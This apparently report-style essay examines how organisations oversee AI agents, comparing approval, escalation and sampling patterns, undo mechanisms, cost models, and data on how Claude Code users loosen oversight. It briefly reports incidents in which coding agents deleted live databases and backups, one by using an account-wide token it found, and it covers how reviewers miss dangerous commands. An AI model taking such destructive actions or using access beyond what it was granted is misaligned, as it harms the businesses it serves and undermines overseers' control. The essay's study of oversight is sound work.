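In its 2026 framework, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to define "significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval" for AI agents, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The triggers for approval are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and limits set by the user. For the refund agent, a sudden run of payments to one address would be outlier behaviour.

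This is exception escalation, with prepare-for-approval at the checkpoints. A person does not need to approve every action, but being able to intervene is not enough when an action meets a trigger.

Bengio and colleagues also offer their own guidance, which draws on experts from 13 countries but has no legal force. They list approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight as complementary methods, and advise developers to relax approval requirements only when performance data support it. They report that Singapore's cybersecurity agency and TC260, a Chinese standards committee, both treat the exploitation of reviewers' cognitive limits as a distinct risk of agents.

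The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked for comments on the security of AI agents. Microsoft replied that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, and Anthropic and Perplexity warned about approval fatigue. These replies are not official guidance, and the companies sell agents and have a commercial interest in fewer compulsory checks.

### Green's criticism and the case for a responsible person

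In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that requiring human oversight can do harm if people are unable to provide it. Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight the policies expect. Green argued that the policies therefore give a false sense of security, legitimise flawed systems and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause.

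Suppose a benefits agency uses a system that wrongly refuses 500 of every 10,000 claims. The agency justifies it by promising that caseworkers will catch 75 per cent of these errors, leaving 125. If they catch only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, 432 claims are still wrongly refused. The promise of review made the system look acceptable, and the caseworkers may be blamed for errors they had little chance of catching.

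Green instead proposes institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after approval.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable, but they still want people to supervise agents. They argue that testing beforehand cannot replace human judgement while an agent is running, because nobody can list every sequence of actions it might take.

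A responsible person can also help correct errors they did not spot themselves. If a claimant can reach a caseworker with authority and point out that the system used an old address, the caseworker can listen, check and reverse the decision. This is a good reason to keep the right to human review even where routine approval catches few errors. However, such review helps only people who know that something went wrong and are able to object, so it cannot justify a high error rate.

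Green's objection applies less to the AI Act than to a rule that only requires a human signature. Article 14 treats oversight as protection against risks that may remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy. But if overseers miss most errors, oversight does little to reduce those risks. In SCHUFA, the court also looked beyond the human signature to what determined the outcome.

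### Evidence that oversight works

Few of these rules clearly require proof that reviewers catch errors. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no limit on the rate of missed errors, and Article 26 concerns overseers' competence and authority rather than their results. GDPR Article 22 doesn't set a measure of reviewers' performance either. Article 72 may come closest, because the provider's monitoring must show whether the system still meets requirements that include Article 14. A provider could reasonably conclude that it needs data on overseers' performance, though the text mentions only the system's performance.

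The performance data that Bengio and colleagues recommend could show that an agent makes few errors, which may justify giving it more autonomy, but would not show that a reviewer would notice the next error.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a hiring system has a stop button and that its overseers attended a course. An experiment could plant errors, such as unjustified rejections, and measure how many the overseers miss. This would expose a team that approved everything, even if it had passed the checklist.

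The Omnibus directs the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could specify the kind of test it expects.

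## Matching the pattern to the work and changing it as evidence comes in

The law leaves the retailer free to choose how it supervises refunds, and the best choice depends on the work. Seven conditions matter most.

| Condition | Observe-only | Prepare-for-approval | Exception escalation | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a wrong action | Unknown | Large | Large in a few recognisable cases | Small |
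| Reversibility | Untested | Poor | Good in ordinary cases | Good |
| When an error shows | Unknown | After the damage | Beforehand, through some warning sign | Soon afterwards |
| Volume | Enough to measure errors | Low | High | High |
| Time before the action is needed | People do the work meanwhile | Long enough for a review | Short, except in referred cases | Very short |
| What a reviewer can judge | The system's decision, against a human one | The proposal | The referred cases | The finished work |
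| Error rate | Unknown | Uncertain or high | Low in ordinary cases | Low and measured |

In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) suggests that software engineers ask how quickly they would learn that an agent was wrong, how cleanly they could undo its work, and what would prove the work correct. By these criteria, a task's name is a poor guide to how much autonomy an agent should have. Osmani argues that a change to a payment system can support more autonomy than automated documentation if the payment system has strong tests and the change is easy to reverse, while nobody has a reliable source to check the documentation against.

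Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, advise smaller companies to start with work that is frequent, digital and easy to verify, and where a mistake can cause only a limited loss. One example is checking an invoice against the order and the delivery receipt. They advise against starting with employment decisions, large payments or legal commitments. Their advice is based on reasoning, not a field study.

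The conditions can conflict. If a thief is using a customer's account, the harm from a wrongful closure favours requiring a clerk's approval, but the shortage of time favours letting the agent act. The retailer can split the action so that the agent freezes the account for an hour, which is easy to reverse, and a clerk decides whether to close it.

### Making actions easier to undo

The retailer can make other actions safer in similar ways. It could hold each refund until evening, save the agent's emails as drafts that go out after 20 minutes, limit how much the agent can pay one customer in a month, and keep backups of every record the agent can change. The payment limit reduces how much a mistake can cost, though it doesn't make payments reversible.

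A delay helps only if somebody checks the refunds before they are paid. If clerks sample 5 per cent of the held refunds, most one-off errors still go out that evening. The delay helps more when the sample reveals a common fault, because the retailer can then search the whole day's refunds before paying any of them.

A safeguard can exist and still fail, as an incident at PocketOS, which makes rental-management software, showed in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the company's founder had a coding agent working on a routine task in a test environment. When the agent met an obstacle, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the company's live database, and the same command deleted its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in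 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

The hosting company, Railway, already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website. According to Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for the entire account and used an older programming interface that deleted volumes immediately. Railway later recovered the data. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour period for the programming interface, and the company also began delaying backup deletion. An undo period therefore has to cover every way the agent can delete data, and at least one backup should be inaccessible with the agent's credentials.

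After a similar accident at DataTalks.Club, an online course provider, the owner added backups in more places, daily restore tests, and protection against deletion. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* points out that none of these measures changed the agent.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) treats an action as fully restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email to a customer fails the last requirement as soon as it arrives, even if the retailer keeps a copy.

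They sort actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each:

| Class | Example at the retailer | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looking up an order | Act alone |
| Restorable | Editing a private file with a saved copy | Act, then notify |
| Compensable at a known, limited cost | Ordering a parcel that the carrier will cancel for a fee | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand |
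| Hard to recover | Changing who can access an account | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Sending a customer's data to an outsider | Never act alone |

Restoring an old state can also destroy later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file always erased an edit that somebody else had made after the agent's. Merging the versions instead kept the later edit if it was in a different paragraph, and left the decision to a person if both edits were on the same line. Deleting a database table that the agent had created by mistake also deleted a row that someone had since added.

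The classes are uncertain. When one of the two authors reviewed the draft labels of 148 tools with help from an AI model, only 75 of the reviewer's ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter. Ready-made undo functions are also rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some way to roll back in 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could undo effects outside the system.

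### The expected cost of each pattern

The break-even rule for approval extends to a comparison of patterns. *p*, *L*, *c* and *r* again stand for the error probability, the loss, the review cost and the reviewer's catch rate. Let *t* be the share of bad actions that the trigger refers, *q* the share of all actions it refers, and *s* the share that people sample. The average cost per action is then:

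| Pattern | Cost of review | Loss from errors |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | *pL* |
| Full approval | *c* | *p*(1 − *r*)*L* |
| Exception escalation | *qc* | *p*(1 − *tr*)*L* |
| Sampling | *sc* | *pL* |

In escalation, the catch rates multiply because an error is stopped only if the trigger refers it to a reviewer who then recognises it. The sampling row assumes that review comes too late to recover anything. All four rows leave out acceptable actions that a reviewer wrongly stops.

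*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) analyses a cheap model that screens work for a more expensive one, using much the same quantities. It warns that *p* has to be measured on ordinary work. A test set with planted errors can measure *t* and *r*, but not *p*, because the tester chose its share of errors.

Suppose reviewers catch 75 per cent of bad actions, the trigger refers 10 per cent of all actions, including 60 per cent of the bad ones, and people sample 5 per cent. These figures and the others below are invented but plausible.

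| | $40 refund | Email to a customer | Deletion in a live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Average loss from an error | $40 | $100 | $50,000 |
| Cost of a review | $1 | $0.50 | $25 |
| **Average cost per action** | | | |
| No review | $0.80 | $1.00 | $250 |
| Full approval | $1.20 | $0.75 | $87.50 |
| Exception escalation | $0.54 | $0.60 | $140 |
| Sampling | $0.85 | $1.03 | $251.25 |

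For the refund, escalation is the cheapest pattern, and full approval costs more than not checking. This result depends mainly on how well the trigger catches bad refunds. If it caught 17 per cent of them or fewer while still referring 10 per cent of all refunds, the reviews would cost more than they saved. Full approval would be cheapest only if more than 7.5 per cent of refunds were bad.

A system's accuracy does not show how well a trigger will work on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

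For the email, escalation is only slightly cheaper than approval, and the loss from a wrong email is the hardest figure to estimate. Most wrong emails cost little, perhaps $5 for an apology and a correction. But if one in 20 reveals another customer's details, at a cost of $1,900, the average loss is about $100. If one in ten did, the average would be about $195, above the $150 at which full approval becomes cheaper.

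A trigger aimed at disclosures would do better than either. It could compare every name and order number in the draft with the recipient's record. If it caught 90 per cent of disclosures and no other errors, it would refer fewer than 5 per cent of the wrong emails, but those emails would account for about 86 per cent of the potential loss. The average cost would fall to about 41 cents, even if the trigger still referred 10 per cent of all emails. When losses vary this much, *t* should measure the share of the loss that the trigger catches rather than the share of errors.

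Full approval is clearly the cheapest option for the deletion if the reviewer is attentive. If the reviewer catches only 13.6 per cent of bad deletions, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, approval would cost $241, little better than the $250 cost of no review. Making deletions reversible would be the better remedy.

Suppose a 48-hour undo period reduces the loss to $500 of an engineer's time. No review then costs $2.50 per deletion, sampling $3.75 and full approval almost $26. But this assumes somebody always notices a wrong deletion within 48 hours. If one in ten goes unnoticed until the period ends, the average loss is $5,450, and escalation is cheapest at about $17. Before it relies on the undo period, the company therefore has to know how quickly people discover missing data.

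The harm from errors relative to the burden of reviews can matter more than the quality of the classifier. Turan's test counted letting a catastrophic action through as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and the best threshold under that weighting sent almost everything to a person. Turan chose that ratio and acknowledges that a less extreme one would change the result.

Sampling looks poor in the table because the formula leaves out the value of what the retailer learns. Checking 100 refunds a day at $1 each costs $36,500 a year. A fault that doubles the error rate from 2 to 4 per cent causes 40 extra wrong refunds a day, which cost $1,600. With two such faults a year, sampling pays for itself if it helps the retailer end each one about 11 days sooner. The retailer should therefore add sampling to escalation.

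Without such learning, reviewing a random part of the work rarely makes sense, because if one review is worth its cost, so is the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which reviewing everything or nothing is cheapest unless errors propagate and an unreviewed action costs less on average than a review. It adds that nobody has measured the harm per unreviewed action, or how far errors propagate, for agents in production. Any such comparison therefore relies on estimates, and the retailer should check whether doubling or halving each one would change its choice.

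### Evidence for loosening

As the retailer learns more about *p* and *r*, the best pattern may change. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) gives each of an agent's skills one of four trust levels, from drafting without acting to acting freely with a later audit. The level is stored as a dated record that no agent can edit. The paper leaves open how results should move a skill from one level to another.

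In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a rule for changing a skill's level of autonomy. They divide the skill's outputs into equal groups and count how many in each group a person corrected. The skill moves up if its correction rate is below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three groups earlier, and a person authorises the change. If a validated automatic scorer is available, enough of the outputs must pass that too. The skill moves down automatically when corrections become too frequent or the inputs look too unfamiliar.

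One part of this rule is too strict, because an agent that needed no corrections from the start could never show a falling rate. A larger problem, which Weber and Taneja acknowledge, is that corrections also fall when reviewers stop checking. They recommend planting errors to tell this apart from real improvement in the agent. Their small test measured the quality of a model's answers and did not try out the promotion rule.

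The retailer could instead base promotion on the cost comparison. With the figures above, sampling alone is cheaper than full approval if fewer than about 3.2 per cent of refunds are bad. If clerks approving 1,000 refunds find 15 bad ones, and planted errors show that they catch 75 per cent, the true error rate is below about 3.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At 2,000 refunds a day, the retailer could check 1,000 in half a day, but spreading them over several weeks would be safer because refunds from a single morning may have too much in common.

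Rare actions are much harder to promote to lighter oversight. Escalation is cheaper than full approval for the $50,000 deletion only if fewer than 0.15 per cent of deletions are bad. Showing this by the rule of three would take about 2,000 deletions without an error, or nearly four years at ten a week, and the model would change long before then. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) rules out relaxing the required standard after seeing the test results.

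The kind of test matters as well as its size. Zhao and colleagues grade evidence about systems that run online services on five levels, from weakest to strongest: an untested idea, constructed tests, replayed incidents, live use or user studies, and a controlled comparison of outcomes in production. Only the controlled comparison establishes that a system improves outcomes. A shadow run of the refund agent doesn't meet that standard, so the retailer should follow it with a small live trial before handing over all 2,000 requests.

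### Why evidence does not carry over

Ten thousand correct refunds are weak evidence that the same agent can close accounts. The error rate, the loss and the reviewer's catch rate may all differ, and the agent may use tools that refunds never required. *The Agentic Company OS* gives the example of a sales agent that assesses potential customers freely but may only draft contract negotiations.

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a software team that divides work this way. Its agents install routine updates to third-party code without asking, because automatic tests and a security scanner can check the result. Changes to the login system need an approved plan and review at every step. After three months without an incident, the team gives the agents more freedom over updates, but it keeps the strict rule for login changes because two of them raised serious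 questions in that period. The case is an illustration, not a measured result.

People also seem to want different levels of control for different tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used one agent for five tasks. On average, they rated their desire to approve its actions at 4.65 for writing an email and 2.50 for a recommendation they could ignore. A single setting for the whole agent would have suited one of those tasks badly.

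Even within refunds, success on small claims is weak evidence of success on large ones, because a $400 refund attracts more skilled fraud than a $40 one. The retailer should count its evidence separately for each range of refund amounts.

### Events that tighten oversight

Evidence can also remain valid but stop applying to the work it came from when conditions change. Shajari (2026) draws this distinction in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. Tests of a trading agent in calm markets do not justify letting it trade alone in a crash, even if the tests were sound and the agent has not changed. Shajari has tested the proposed system only with simulated trading.

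| Event | Immediate response for refunds | What allows loosening again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or new instructions | Keep the old version working and run the new one in observe-only | Good results on fixed cases and live requests, then a small live trial |
| Replacement of the model without notice | Return refunds to approval | A new set of checked refunds |
| New tool, such as one that issues gift cards | Require approval for each use of it | Separate evidence for that tool |
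| Drift alarm | Check more cases; return the affected refunds to approval if the alarm is confirmed | A repaired cause and a normal error rate |
| One severe error | Block that kind of action | An automatic check that prevents the error |
| Fall in the clerks' catch rate | Stop counting approvals as evidence | Better results on planted errors |

Software can apply most of these responses without waiting for a person. In *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording and checking the work of coding agents, software lowers an agent's autonomy for a class of tasks when a measure passes its limit, for example after a model upgrade. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which describes agents that repair computer networks, too many failures on one type of incident lower the agent's authority for that type only.

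Limiting the response this way helps avoid a needless return to full approval, which, with the figures above, would cost the retailer 66 cents more per refund than escalation, or about $1,300 a day. Loosening oversight by mistake can cost far more and take longer to notice, so it makes sense to let software tighten the rules but require a person to relax them.

When a limit or rule changes, actions already under way need to be checked again. In Shajari's example, an approved trading order is waiting in a queue when the agent's limit is reduced. The system rechecks the order just before it takes effect and rejects it if the approval predates the change. The retailer should likewise recheck any refunds awaiting payment when it tightens a rule.

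### How Claude Code users change their oversight

Most people who use agents don't follow a written rule for when to reduce oversight. The best evidence on how their oversight changes comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, a coding agent that asked for approval of each action by default during the period studied. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

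More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, stopping it in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead actively monitor the agent, intervening when something goes wrong.

Some of the company's internal figures fit this reading. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If an agent makes fewer mistakes, a competent supervisor should step in less often.

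The figures are also consistent with growing complacency. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised them as showing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Even these users let 91 per cent of turns run without interruption. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier.

Users' reasons for interrupting Claude give little evidence that they were watching for danger. Apart from missing context and corrections, the most common reason was that Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17 per cent). Users also interrupted because they had received enough help (7 per cent), wanted to take the next step themselves (7 per cent) or had changed the requirements (5 per cent). No category was about stopping a dangerous action, though some of the corrections may have prevented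 harm.

The trend alone does not establish either reading. New users started with manual approval because it was the default, so part of the change may be people finding the setting they preferred. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. And the study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from others from the start.

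The 0.8 per cent of tool calls in the study that appeared irreversible still amounts to about 8,000 calls, made by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of calls, but Anthropic found that its classifier often wrongly detected human involvement. Involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67 per cent of calls) than on the simplest (87 per cent).

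Only 0.8 per cent of the actions were irreversible, which makes lighter oversight reasonable for much of this work but does not show that people watched those actions more closely. By contrast, 21 per cent of the 536 tools that Waghmare and Sufi catalogued could have irreversible effects. An agent may therefore rarely take an irreversible action even if it has many tools that could.

Anthropic's later experiment with 1,053 testers showed that approval by habit is a real problem, so people who turn prompts off may give up little protection. But nobody has shown that they catch more by monitoring the agent instead. Researchers could test this by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions in automatically approved sessions and counting how often users stop them. The result might apply only to programming. Anthropic notes that people can run code to see whether it works, but a lawyer who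 supervises an agent's contracts has no equivalent test.

### Whether loosening is one-way

A sceptic could object that rules for demotion make little difference because the pressure for speed always favours looser oversight. Each relaxation saves time immediately, while the errors it allows are rare and may appear months later. Osmani describes this happening among programmers, who treat an agent's autonomy as a mark of status or grant it far too much access because they are tired of approving its requests.

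Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the share of command-line users who had written a rule letting shell commands run without approval was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also found that 62 per cent of users had at some time turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Business users of auto mode propose about 25 per cent more code changes, according to the company. This may be because more productive developers adopted it sooner, but the figure still gives managers a reason to loosen oversight.

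This evidence doesn't prove that loosening is permanent. The announcement doesn't include how many people later restored their prompts, and moving from no checks to auto mode's classifier tightens oversight. Railway and the owner of DataTalks.Club also tightened their safeguards, but only after a database was lost. The objection is therefore persuasive when there is no rule, and it is a good reason to make tightening automatic.

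The retailer can also set an end date each time it loosens oversight. If permission to pay refunds without approval lapses after three months, the stricter pattern returns unless somebody produces current evidence to renew it. The person who decides on renewal should not be someone whose team gains from the saved time.

An automatic rule still fails if nobody is available to carry it out. Reviewing all 2,000 daily refunds takes about 67 hours, the work of eight or nine clerks, while reviewing a 5 per cent sample takes just over three hours. Once the retailer has moved those clerks to other jobs, it cannot go back to approving every refund without creating a backlog. It could keep enough trained clerks to review the riskiest refunds and lower the agent's spending limit for the rest, since a lower limit takes effect immediately and needs no extra staff.
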